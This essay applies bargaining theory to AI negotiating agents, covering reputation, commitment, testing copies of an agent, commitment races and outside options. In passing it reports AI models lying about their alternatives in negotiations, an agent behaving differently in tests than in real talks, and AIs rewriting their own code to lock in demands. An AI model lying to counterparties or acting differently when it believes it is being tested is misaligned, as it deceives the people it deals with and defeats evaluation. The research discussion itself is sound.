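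This is bad for an AI agent that everyone knows will eventually give in, although an agent's share shrinks only slowly as the other side grows surer that it will. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a variant by Shinsuke Kambe in which each side can name any demand and then, with a known probability, becomes committed to it. The two sides choose demands that add up to exactly the whole surplus, so they agree at once. If the buyer's probability is one in 10 and the sides are equally patient, a seller with the same probability gets half of the surplus. She gets a third if her probability is one in 100, a fifth if it is one in 10,000 and a seventh if it is one in a million.

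In Abreu and Gul's model, adding a bonus for reaching agreement has the same effect as impatience. Suppose the seller's agent values closing at an extra $1,000, and delay erodes this bonus at the same 10% a week. Waiting now costs the agent $260 a week, while the gain if the buyer gives in is still $800. The buyer's weekly rate of giving in rises from 0.2 to 0.325, so a buyer who keeps holding out looks stubborn sooner. If each side had a 10% chance of being stubborn and neither had a bonus, nobody would give in at once. With the bonus, the seller's agent gives in at once 59% of the time, provided that the buyer knows about the bonus.

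### When only one side can be stubborn

In a real negotiation the seller could also suggest a compromise of $18,000. Abreu and Gul show that this hardly matters if both sides can make offers often enough. Their stubborn types never change their demands, so a seller who changes hers reveals that she is rational. Roger Myerson analysed the resulting situation, where one side is known to be rational and the other may be stubborn, in his 1991 game theory textbook.

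Myerson found that if one side may be stubborn and the other is rational, the rational side agrees almost immediately to what the stubborn type would demand. This holds however small the chance of stubbornness is, and whichever side is more patient, as long as offers come quickly. Fanning and Wolitzky explain why even a one-in-a-thousand chance has this effect. Suppose the seller is rational and the buyer may be stubborn. Refusing the buyer's offer makes sense only if the seller thinks he may soon give in. Each time he doesn't, she has to think it more likely that he is stubborn, so there must be some last date by which she would give in. Just before that date, a rational buyer won't give in, because he is about to win. The seller therefore gains nothing by waiting through that final stretch and should give in at the start of it. That becomes the new last date, and the same argument applies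 again until there is no delay left.

A buyer whose stubborn type demands 90% therefore gets about 90% from a seller who can never be stubborn. In the table, the same demand failed against a seller with a 1% chance of being stubborn. So even a small chance of really being stubborn helps an agent a great deal, and an agent that is certain to be reasonable loses that benefit.

The argument relies on the demanding assumption that both bargainers reason correctly about each other's reasoning, all the way back from the end. It also depends on what the stubborn types are like. In Abreu and Gul's example, a stubborn type demands one share but would accept 80% of it. The other side can then make the lower offer, and a rational player may do better by refusing it and revealing that he is rational. Alexander Wolitzky found another exception, in which some buyers act stubborn for a long time and then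 accept anything. If these buyers are more common than buyers who never yield, the seller is right to wait.

Wolitzky also calculated the share a possibly stubborn bargainer can be sure of when the opponent is rational but the two sides' expectations need not match. That share is 1/(1 − ln z), or about 30% of the surplus if z is 10% and 18% if z is 1%. To secure it, the bargainer has to announce a demand that rises over time to make up for the delay. Getting most of the surplus requires the seller to have the expectations the model assigns her.

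In all these examples, the seller has no other buyer and no deadline. An attractive alternative can remove the reason to pretend to be stubborn, and a deadline changes when each side gives way.

### When stubbornness is rare on both sides

If almost nobody is stubborn on either side, moderate demands do better in the model. Suppose the buyer still offers $17,600 but the seller now asks for only $18,000, an even split. She gives way at a rate of 0.5 a week and he at 0.4, so holding out improves her reputation faster than his. With the original chances of being stubborn, 10% for him and 1% for her, this doesn't make up for her weaker starting reputation, and she gives in at once 82% of the time. If the chances are one in 10,000 for him and one in 100,000 for her, their reputations for stubbornness reach certainty at the same time. At one in a billion for him and one in ten billion for her,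 he gives in at once 90% of the time.

The buyer is ten times as likely to be stubborn in all three cases. But the rarer stubbornness is, the longer a side has to hold out before the other is convinced, and over a long contest, how fast a side becomes convincing matters more than how likely it was to be stubborn at the start. Abreu and Gul show that if stubbornness becomes rare at the same pace on both sides, and stubborn types make a wide enough variety of demands, delay disappears and side i gets a share of r_j/(r_i + r_j), where r_i is side i's discount rate. Equally patient sides split the surplus evenly. If the buyer's discount rate is 5% a week and the seller's is 10%, the buyer gets two thirds. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, which has no stubborn types, gives the same shares when offers are frequent.

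So hardliners gain when they are much more likely to be stubborn than the people they face. The mere possibility of irrationality isn't enough. A tenfold gap in the chance of being stubborn cancels out only if stubbornness is extremely rare, and someone selling a house is unlikely to think that only one buyer in 10,000 is truly stubborn.

### Do people behave this way?

*Bargaining and Reputation* by Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in the laboratory. Two players named their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, the players entered a concession stage in which either could give in at any moment but neither could change a demand. Players did not know whether their opponent was another person or a computer that always insisted on one fixed demand. In a control treatment, every opponent was a person.

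People made the computer's demand more often when they might be facing a computer than in the control treatment. The theory predicts this, since people can imitate real hardliners when some are present. But Fanning and Wolitzky point out that many players still asked for an even split, and that agreement took longer than the model predicts. Because waiting destroys value, the players also lost more from this toughness than the model predicts.

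Embrey and colleagues also found signs of "complementary" types, people who ask only for what a hardliner would leave them. The idea comes from an evolutionary model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, in which any population that contains a stubborn type demanding 70% must also contain one that demands exactly 30%. An agreement-seeking agent could behave similarly, and hardliners do well when they meet such a partner.

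Other experiments suggest that people's stubbornness is often about fairness. In a 1979 study by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, pairs divided the chances of winning a prize. When the prize was worth the same to both players, they always split the chances equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered at two points, equal chances and equal expected winnings, and some pairs never agreed. More recently, Jack Fanning and Andrew Kloosterman let one player make all the offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Most pairs came close to agreeing immediately on equal shares. This fits Myerson's result if the player receiving the offers might refuse anything less than half. That possibility protects the player, and an AI agent known not to care about fairness in this way would lack the protection.

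The experiments also contradict the model's prediction that a rational player who changes a demand even slightly will have to give in completely. Participants make small concessions and carry on bargaining.

### Many copies, one reputation

An AI agent that gives way in a negotiation may reveal more than a person would, because it may be one of thousands of copies of the same model, and a buyer can use what he learns from one copy against the others. Models in the same family do seem to bargain in similar ways. Zhu and colleagues found that rates of lying varied widely between families but were low across all the versions of xAI's Grok that they tested. They didn't measure stubbornness, though, and two copies with different instructions may bargain quite differently.

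Having many negotiations at stake could make an agent firmer. Schelling thought the advantage went to the side that could point to other negotiations where conceding now would hurt it. A union that deals with many plants can make this argument convincingly to a firm that deals with only one union.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, extend Abreu and Gul's model to one central player who bargains with two others at the same time. The central player is stubborn in both negotiations or in neither, and everyone sees every concession. Once she gives way to one opponent, the other knows that she is rational, so she has to give way there too. They prove that linking the negotiations never makes her better off than keeping them separate, and can make her worse off.

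For example, suppose an agent is selling two identical houses, each with a surplus of $4,000, and every party demands 60% of the surplus. The agent has a 2% chance of being stubborn, the first buyer 10% and the second 1%. If the negotiations were separate, the agent would expect $1,600 from the first buyer. The second buyer would give in immediately half the time, so the agent would expect $2,000 from him and $3,600 in total. When the negotiations are linked, the first buyer can wait while the agent and the second buyer hold out against each other. The second buyer no longer gives in at the start. Instead, the agent immediately gives in to both buyers 37% of the time, and its expected total falls to $3,200. The second buyer, the weakest of the three, benefits from the presence of a tougher buyer.

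The agent loses here only because the first buyer is the most likely of the three to be stubborn. If the agent were at least as likely to be stubborn as either buyer, linking the negotiations would change nothing, but an agent known for closing deals is unlikely to meet that condition. It may also have a problem that the model leaves out, because copies of an AI agent work for different principals. The model's central player bears all the harm from damaging her own reputation. A seller who lets her copy of the agent accept $17,600 today gets her money, while most of the harm from the damage to the agent's reputation falls on other people's negotiations.

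A record of deals does not by itself show that a model is soft. The leading models that Liang and Xu set against one another always reached a deal, but a stubborn agent whose counterparties always gave way would have the same record. To judge whether a model is soft, a buyer would have to know who conceded and how much.

### Testing a copy before bargaining with it

A buyer who has access to the seller's AI agent, or to a good enough imitation of it, can run roughly the same negotiation ten times to see what the agent does, which the householder can't do with the man at the door. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is immovable, and that otherwise it gives way in half of all test conversations. A single concession would show that it isn't immovable. If it holds firm in all ten tests, the chance that it is immovable rises to about 91%.

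Easy testing therefore hurts an agent that only pretends to be stubborn and helps one that really is. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before choosing a move. If the amount given up is so small that the player always simulates, the simulated player in effect moves first and the other sees its move. In one of the paper's examples, the player who can simulate would get 2 and the other 1 if simulation were impossible. When simulating takes almost nothing from the player's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which these payoffs are roughly reversed, because the simulated player can now show that it has committed itself. The simulating player would then be better off without the option. In zero-sum games, only the simulating player benefits.

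In bargaining, the two sides compete over the price, but both lose if there is no deal. A seller should want buyers to test her agent if it will truly refuse anything below $18,000. If it gives way under pressure, she should want to keep them from finding out. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the agent can't tell a test from the real negotiation, or at least can't react to the difference. Otherwise, it could act tough in tests and give way in the real negotiation, and buyers who knew this would learn little from testing it.

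Buyers can also learn from past negotiations. When Liu, Wang and colleagues let two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash bargain 20 times with access to the earlier conversations, the results mostly did not improve. They then added a second model that imitated the opponent's past behaviour, and had the negotiator test several strategies against it before each move. The negotiator's results then improved significantly over repeated negotiations.

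However, an agent that knows its opponent's weakness may still fail to exploit it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that informed agents correctly worked out what the other side wanted, but when they made a concession, they typically gained nothing on the issues that mattered most to them, or even lost ground. A scripted hardliner avoids this problem because it only has to repeat its demand.

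## When both sides commit

Two scripted hardliners, one on each side of the house sale, would repeat their demands until the sale fell through. Schelling showed how this could happen even to careful people. In his "cross my heart" culture, the first side to commit wins if the other side hears about it in time. But if they bargain by letter, a commitment binds its writer as soon as he signs it, while the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer commits to $16,100 on Monday, and the seller commits to $19,900 on Tuesday before the buyer's letter arrives, neither can accept the other's price, and they lose the $4,000 surplus.

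Before signing a commitment, each side therefore has to consider that the other may already have signed one. Schelling thought this favours whoever is known to be unreachable. If the seller knows that the buyer is travelling and gets no post, she knows that her letter can't stop him from signing his own, so she can prevent a stalemate only by not signing hers. If both sides fear a stalemate, they may agree to negotiate in secret, because a public pledge binds only if the public can see the offer and the outcome.

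People who instruct AI agents are in much the same position as the letter writers. If a buyer tells an agent never to pay more than $17,000, and the seller tells another never to take less than $19,000, both have committed without seeing the other's limit. Their agents can follow instructions perfectly and still fail to reach a deal.

### Attempts that may not hold

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) asked whether two rational negotiators who both know the size of the surplus can still fail to agree. In the version of their model published in 2008, each side can try to commit before the talks, but the attempt may fail.

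Suppose the surplus is 1, which is $4,000 in the house example. Each side may try to commit to taking all of it, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the other. A side that is not committed accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves it, even nothing. If neither side is committed, they split the surplus equally.

If both sides try to commit, both attempts hold 64% of the time and there is no sale. Only the buyer's attempt holds 16% of the time, and only the seller's holds another 16%. In either case, the side whose attempt holds gets everything. In the remaining 4%, both attempts fail and they split evenly. Each side therefore expects 0.16 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.18. If one side stays flexible while the other tries, the flexible side gets something only when the other's attempt fails, so it expects 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The side that tries expects 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

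| | Seller tries | Seller stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer tries** | $720 each; no sale 64% of the time | Buyer $3,600, seller $400 |
| **Buyer stays flexible** | Buyer $400, seller $3,600 | $2,000 each |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by trying to commit than by staying flexible, whatever the other does. So both try, and each expects $720, although each would get $2,000 if neither tried. Asking for less doesn't help either. If the seller is committed to taking everything, the buyer gets nothing however little he demands, and if she isn't, he could have got everything by demanding it.

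This doesn't depend on the 0.8 figure. If an attempt holds with probability q, a side facing one gains q(1 − q)/2 by making its own, which is positive for any q between 0 and 1. The chance of breakdown is q², so deals fail more often as commitments become more reliable.

If commitments always hold, a side that is sure the other will commit gains nothing by committing too, so even a small cost deters it. One party can then take the whole surplus, as Schelling's argument suggests. But each would like to be that party, and in the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, they usually both commit and the deal fails. If committing costs $40 in the house example, each side commits 98% of the time and 96% of the sales fail.

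Suppose the seller's agent gets a bonus of b for reaching an agreement but can't sell below $16,000. If the buyer tries to commit, trying to commit as well is now worth $720 + 0.36b to the agent, and staying flexible is worth $400 + b, so the agent stays flexible when b is above $500. The house then always sells, and the combined gain rises from $1,440 to $4,000. But the buyer's share rises from $720 to $3,600, while the seller's falls from $720 to $400.

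Two agents with such a bonus would be playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each agent would rather commit if the other is going to give way, but would rather give way than have both commit.

### When greed makes the other side firmer

Crawford (1982) first modeled Schelling's idea formally, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. In this model, each side states a demand and only then learns how much it would lose by backing down, but it never learns the other side's loss. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyzes a version in which the loss is either zero or too large to accept.

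Suppose each side has a 20% chance of facing a prohibitive penalty for backing down, and otherwise faces none. In one equilibrium, each demands 60% of the surplus, so the buyer offers $17,600 and the seller asks for $18,400. A side that faces no penalty backs down, so the talks fail only if both sides face one, which happens 4% of the time. Each side gains $1,920 on average, slightly less than the $2,000 each would get by agreeing on $18,000 from the start.

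They can't rely on $18,000, though, because the buyer would be tempted to ask for nearly everything. There is a 16% chance that he is stuck and the seller isn't, and he gains almost $2,000 more, but only a 4% chance that both are stuck and he loses his $2,000. The rest of the time he can back down without losing anything. Dutta shows that whenever a prohibitive cost is less likely than not, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown.

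The result changes if a side's loss from backing down can fall between zero and prohibitive, and both sides learn these losses almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. Dutta's example is the Indian activist Anna Hazare's campaign for an anti-corruption law. When Hazare and the government made incompatible demands, nobody knew which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had more to lose by backing down, and the government gave way.

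Suppose the buyer offers $16,800, the seller asks for $18,800, and backing down will cost both of them the same amount. By accepting the other's price, the buyer would gain $1,200 minus that cost, and the seller would gain $800 minus it. If the cost is $1,000, the seller would lose by backing down but the buyer would still gain, so the buyer has to give in because his offer left her so little. If the cost is below $800, either side would gain by giving in, but Dutta proves that slight uncertainty about the exact cost means the greedier side still has to give in. Each side therefore wants to be a little less greedy than the other, until their demands are compatible. If the two costs are independent, breakdown also disappears, provided that high costs are likely enough.

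Ellingsen and Miettinen get so much conflict because they assume a commitment is equally likely to hold however little it leaves the other side. That may be wrong for a politician who answers to the public, but it seems about right for a price limit in an AI agent's code. If a seller's limit is $19,000, the code blocks a sale at $18,999 as firmly as one at $16,001.

### Costly concessions and the Kalai solution

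*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models talks that can continue after both sides refuse to back down. In each round, both sides name a demand. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each side can stick to its own or accept the other's offer, with a penalty for accepting that grows with the excess. If both stick, they try again in the next round, when the deal is worth less to them.

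Suppose a round's delay costs 10% of the deal's value, and backing down costs the buyer $15, and the seller $10, for every dollar by which their demands overlap. At a starting price of $18,000, each side gains $2,000 and expects the same next round, which is worth $1,800 now. The buyer then demands another $16. If the seller accepts, she keeps $2,000 − $16 − $160 = $1,824, more than the $1,800 from waiting. If the buyer withdrew his demand, he would pay $240 and keep $1,760, less than he would get by waiting. He will clearly hold to his demand, so she gives in.

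An even split is therefore unstable, and the buyer can keep pushing the price down until it is close to $17,600. At $17,600, he gains $2,400 and she gains $1,600. Any further push small enough for her to accept is also small enough for him to take back, so she no longer has to give in. With these costs, prices from about $17,540 to $17,690 are all stable. If both costs rise in the same proportion, the range shrinks towards $17,600.

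This outcome is a Kalai solution, named after the economist Ehud Kalai. It keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed ratio and makes them as large as the surplus allows. In this example the ratio is 3 to 2, because the buyer's cost of retreat is one and a half times the seller's. The ratio also depends on patience. If the buyer lost only 5% per round, the ratio would be 3 to 1 and the price about $17,000.

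The agreement is immediate because a failed round isn't final and because a small overlap is easier to concede than a large one. A demand that corners the other side only makes it hold firm. The result also assumes that the two sides never follow a plan both would prefer to drop. Dutta considers this assumption reasonable for people who know each other well. Without it, the two sides may start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds.

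### Weak commitments and the Nash solution

In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues in its talks with creditors. In July he signed a preliminary agreement for an €86 billion rescue that crossed almost all of his "red lines". Tatur argues in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that people make commitments most observers expect to fail because these commitments influence the eventual compromise.

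In Tatur's model, each side names a price and tries to commit to it, but the attempt rarely succeeds, and neither side can see whether the other's did. A side whose attempt fails can either insist on its price or compromise. If both compromise, they agree on a price between the two.

Suppose each attempt to commit has a 1% chance of holding. The buyer offers $17,980, the seller asks for $18,020, and they normally meet at $18,000. If the seller insisted on her price, she would gain an extra $20 in the 99% of cases where the buyer is free. In the 1% where he is bound, she would lose the $1,980 she could have had by accepting his offer. The expected gain and loss are equal, so she is just willing to compromise. If he had offered any less, she would have insisted and he would have paid her price.

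As the chance of being bound falls towards zero, both prices approach $18,000, the Nash solution, where the product of the two sides' gains is largest. At $18,000 the product is 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, while at $17,000 it is 3,000 × 1,000, or 3 million. If the buyer's attempts to commit are three times as likely to hold as the seller's, the solution puts more weight on his gain and gives him about three quarters of the surplus. In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, such an advantage disappears as stubbornness becomes rare.

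In Tatur's model, a moderate opening price helps because it affects the compromise. Tatur points out that in the models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen, sides not bound by a commitment fall back on a fixed split, whatever they asked for earlier. Wage talks look more like Tatur's model. In 2015 the German union IG Metall asked for a 5.5% raise in Baden-Württemberg, the employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%.

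*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) reaches an even split with a simpler assumption. Each side chooses how tough to be, and any extra toughness raises the risk of breakdown. The more risk-averse side gets less.

### Commitments that expire

A commitment may also be fully binding but last only one round of bargaining. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, give the example of delegates who return for new instructions after each failed round. At the start of each round, both sides simultaneously commit to the smallest share they will accept. One side then makes an offer. If the other rejects it, the commitments lapse and the rejecting side makes the next offer.

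The side making the offer gains nothing by committing, because it could make the same offer without doing so. The other side can commit to demanding the largest share that its opponent would rather concede than wait another round. So if the buyer makes the first offer, the seller gets the larger share. With many possible rounds, almost no cost of committing and a 10% loss from each delay, she gets 1/1.9 of the surplus, or about 53%. If each delay halves the deal's value, she gets two thirds. In Rubinstein's model, which has no commitments, the buyer gets these larger shares instead. The parties agree at once in both models.

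This requires commitments to lapse and both sides to know whose turn it is. An AI agent might fit if its owner rewrites its price limit after every round. If commitments last longer but can give way at any moment, hard bargaining returns. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, both sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment decays. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster.

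### What people do when both can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a division, and if the responder refused it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum share, and in another both could commit at the same time. The commitments were always binding.

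In theory, the responder should demand €10 and get it, whether or not the proposer can also commit. The proposer has no reason to commit, because he can wait to see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that. In practice, responders committed to roughly half of the €12 when only they could commit, and even closer to half when both could. Proposers also committed to half. By the later rounds, pairs in both versions earned almost all of the available money, while pairs without commitments still lost a significant amount through refusals.

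The participants used commitment to protect an equal share rather than to take the other person's share. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. But an equal split is harder to work out when a buyer and a seller don't know each other's reservation values than when two people are dividing €12. The commitments also never failed, so the experiment didn't test the case in which, under Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, it is worthwhile for both sides to demand everything.

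People may not always notice the danger of a collision. In a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, telling responders beforehand about the proposer's commitment did not change how they committed.

### Commitment races

The models so far give both sides as much time to think as they need. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on a forum for AI alignment research, argues that AI agents might hurry to commit before they have thought enough. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". Such an agent gives in to a counterparty that is already committed, unless it is sufficiently worried about its reputation, but it has a reason to commit and make demands when the counterparty might give in.

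Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, and which of them commits earlier in time matters little. An agent that can predict another's reasoning might learn of a commitment just by thinking about the other agent, so thinking for longer is risky. It may discover that the other agent won't move, and then its best choice is to yield. It could have avoided this by committing earlier, when it knew less.

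Such commitments could be disastrous even if both agents mean to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for and is a different rule from the Kalai solution. When the two AIs meet years later, they go to war.

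The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both price the house at $18,000 if both sides care only about the money. If the seller dislikes risk, so that the value she places on a gain grows only with its square root, the Nash price falls to about $17,333 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky price to about $17,528. If the buyer's agent has then committed to paying no more than the first price, and the seller's agent to accepting no less than the second, the sale fails over a $195 disagreement about what is fair.

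One objection is that an advanced AI would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit begins before an agent is wise enough to choose its commitments well. Another objection is that people seldom ruin each other with threats. The reply is that an AI can make a drastic commitment by altering its own code, can prove it more easily than a person could, and may be harder to retaliate against. That seems plausible for some future AIs but less so for today's bargaining agents, whose limits are easy to change and hard to verify. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was big.

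A more direct challenge came in 2025 from the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It argues that agents have no real need to hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes about what to demand, provided it doesn't look at the other's commitment before making its own. An opponent who commits early to an outrageous demand gains nothing, because the agent doesn't see the demand in time to yield.

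Two agents that avoid looking at each other may still make overlapping demands, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the overlap. Suppose each agent claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. On the house they would have $1,880 each instead of $2,000, which is far better than losing the sale. The second penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could claim 70% in the hope of meeting a timid opponent and, if it was wrong, still keep the 49% it would have had anyway.

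A few days later, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had committed itself without knowing about the exception. If many agents reason this way, committing blindly to an extreme demand becomes worthwhile again, even though each exception looks harmless because it can't encourage anyone who doesn't know about it. An agent may also find it hard to avoid predicting the other side by accident.

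A different defence is to refuse greedy demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. That removes the reward for committing first, but two agents with different ideas of what counts as greedy would still lose some deals.

These arguments are theoretical, and neither post reports a test with AI agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, still treated the problem as open in 2026. It noted that an AI might prove a commitment by handing a negotiation to a subagent whose instructions others can audit. Two AIs could use such subagents to lock in incompatible demands, or to cooperate conditionally, like programs that can read each other's code.

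## Threats to walk away

A buyer who tells the seller "$16,500 or I'm leaving" puts his own gain at risk as well as hers. If he has no other house in mind, he gives up the $2,000 he would gain by paying $18,000. The seller's agent therefore needs to know why he would leave, and his threat could mean at least three things.

A house buyer who threatens to walk away may be giving a warning. Suppose he has found an equally good house for $16,500. He would do better to leave than to pay more for this one, and he is telling the seller so. She loses nothing by matching the price, because he would have left at any higher one. Schelling described such a statement as "no more than a communication of one's own incentives" and noted that it benefits both sides if it works.

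He may be bluffing. There is no other house, and he will pay $18,000 if she stands firm.

Or the buyer may have no other house but have committed himself to leaving at a loss, like the one with the $5,000 bet. This case interested Schelling most. In his account, a person making a distinctive threat says he will do something he would rather not do, whether before or after the other side refuses, so a warning isn't a threat. The buyer binds himself because he expects never to have to leave, since the surer the seller is that he would, the less likely she is to refuse.

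Someone who can't commit himself to carrying out a threat can make it believable in other ways. Schelling suggested that he might pretend to underestimate how much leaving would hurt him, so that the other side expects him to leave. He might also act vengeful, though people who really are vengeful do this best. Or he might hand the matter to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat and isn't harmed by doing so. An AI agent suits this last role because it loses nothing by ending a conversation when instructed to.

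The seller mostly has to defend herself in advance, because disbelieving a threat doesn't help once the other side has really committed itself. She can make herself hard to reach, or show that she is too obstinate to listen. Schelling's example was a police officer who carries numbered tickets that can't be erased and writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver. By the time the driver can threaten anything, the officer can no longer give in.

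### When an alternative changes the price

A buyer may truthfully say that he has another house in view but have no reason to choose it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued in *An outside option experiment* that an outside option should not affect the deal unless the party who has it would do better by leaving. Economists call this the outside option principle.

Suppose a buyer and a seller have $100 to divide. They take turns making offers, and each round of delay costs them 1% of the value. The seller may have an alternative, which she can take whenever she turns down an offer.

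1. With no alternative, whoever makes the offer gives the other side just what it could get by waiting a round. The shares that fit this rule are $50.25 for the side making the offer and $49.75 for the other. As the cost of delay shrinks, both approach $50.
2. Now give the seller an alternative worth $30. The buyer offers her $49.75. She can accept, or wait for something worth the same, or leave and get $30. She won't leave, and the buyer knows it, so her alternative changes nothing.
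3. If the alternative is worth $60, she would rather leave than take $49.75, so the buyer has to offer $60. He need not offer more. If she refused and made the next offer herself, she could get $60.40, but a round later that is worth only about $59.80. The buyer keeps $40, which is better than losing the deal.

An older method gives each side the value of its alternative and divides the rest equally, so the seller would get $65 in the second case and $80 in the third. In the house sale, the outside option principle implies that a firm offer of $17,000 from a second buyer leaves the price at $18,000, while an offer of $19,000 raises it to $19,000.

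In the $60 case, the surplus is only $40, and the buyer gets all of it. An outside option guarantees the seller a minimum but no share of the gain above it. An AI agent that wins almost none of the surplus for a principal with a strong alternative may therefore have bargained as well as is possible under this theory.

An alternative has a different effect if a party can enjoy it during the talks. If the seller could collect rent until the sale, and the rent was worth $30 to her over time, waiting would hurt her less and the older method's $65 would be right.

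The principle also depends on when a party can leave. If the seller can leave as soon as the buyer rejects her offer, she can present that offer as final, and the theory allows many outcomes, including long delays. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with two possible buyers. If everyone uses strategies that ignore past offers, the seller gets half of the keener buyer's value or all of the other's, whichever is greater. Other equilibria allow any price from half of the keener buyer's value to all of it, which in the house example means $18,000 to $20,000.

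An outside option can even hurt the side that has it. In *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, Watson describes a manufacturer who can launch an inventor's product and earn 10, but whose contract requires him to pay the inventor 9. He could instead delay the launch and ask for new terms. The outside-option principle predicts that he would get 5, because launching under the old contract is worth only 1 to him. But there is another equilibrium in which he gets 1. If he expects to gain nothing by negotiating, he has no reason to delay the launch, and the inventor has no reason to offer him anything. Without the option to launch under the old contract, he would have got 5. An outside option hurts in this way only when leaving is nearly as good as agreeing for the two sides taken together, so the result rarely applies to a house sale.

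### What people do with their alternatives

Binmore and colleagues tested the principle against the older method in an experiment and reported that it predicted outcomes comparatively well. Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, later varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would end and who moved first. Their results largely contradicted the theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a bigger difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ more.

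Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, imposed fewer rules. They gave 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, a series of bargaining problems about virtual chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, whose eggs earned them real money. They could chat, exchange proposals or quit. Some farms were more productive than others, and the two players could get different amounts if they failed to agree.

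On average, agreements came closest to a rule called "deal-me-out". It divides the money equally unless that would leave one side with less than it could get without a deal. In that case, it picks the acceptable agreement nearest to an equal split. With $100 to divide, someone whose alternative is worth $30 gets $50, and someone whose alternative is worth $60 gets $60. The outside option principle gives the same amounts. The Nash solution, which behaves like the older method here, matched the agreements poorly.

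The most common agreement was an equal split, even though in five of the twelve problems it left one side worse off than no deal. A significant fraction of pairs chose it anyway, and it became rare only in problems where one side had to give up 62% or more of what it would have had without a deal. In the other problems, that side gave up at most 44%, which is like taking $50 when leaving would have paid about $89. These people may have cared about fairness, or they may have had something like an agreement bonus. Either way, a counterparty with no alternative could get half from them just by asking for it.

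### Mistaking a weak alternative for a strong one

An agent can make the opposite mistake and concede to a threat that the buyer has no reason to carry out. Suppose the buyer mentions another house that he could buy at a gain of $1,200, or 30% of the $4,000 surplus in the present sale. He does better by staying, because he gains $2,000 here at a price of $18,000. If the seller's agent treats the other house as if it were worth $2,400 to him, it cuts the price to $17,600 and gives away $400. Even if the buyer is telling the truth about the other house, the agent is wrong to lower the price without checking whether that house is a better deal for him than the current offer.

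Often the agent can't be sure whether a buyer's threat to leave is real. Suppose it can offer $17,600, which is certain to keep the buyer, or hold at $18,000 and lose him for good if his alternative is as strong as he suggests. Holding gains $2,000 if the alternative is weak, while conceding gains $1,600 either way. A seller who cares only about the money should hold unless she thinks the buyer is at least 20% likely to leave.

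An agent with an agreement bonus will pay too much to avoid even a small risk of losing a deal. If a seller gains $2,000 from an $18,000 sale compared with no deal, a 5% chance of losing the sale costs the seller $100 on average. An agent with a $10,000 bonus would cut the price by up to $600 to remove that risk, because it would also lose the bonus if the sale fell through.

The best response to a possible warning is usually to ask for evidence because, as Schelling pointed out, it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one. A buyer with a written offer on another house can show it. He may have reasons to keep it private, but his word alone is weak evidence. So is an AI counterparty's. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, where each side's alternative was private, the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2.

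### How an outside option defeats stubbornness

An alternative that is too weak to improve an ordinary deal can still protect a negotiator against a hardliner. In the model of stubborn types, a rational buyer imitates a stubborn one because the seller will eventually conclude that he is stubborn and give in. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) shows that this strategy can fail completely if the seller has an alternative to the deal. When each side would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, both sides reveal that they are rational as soon as they can in the only equilibrium.

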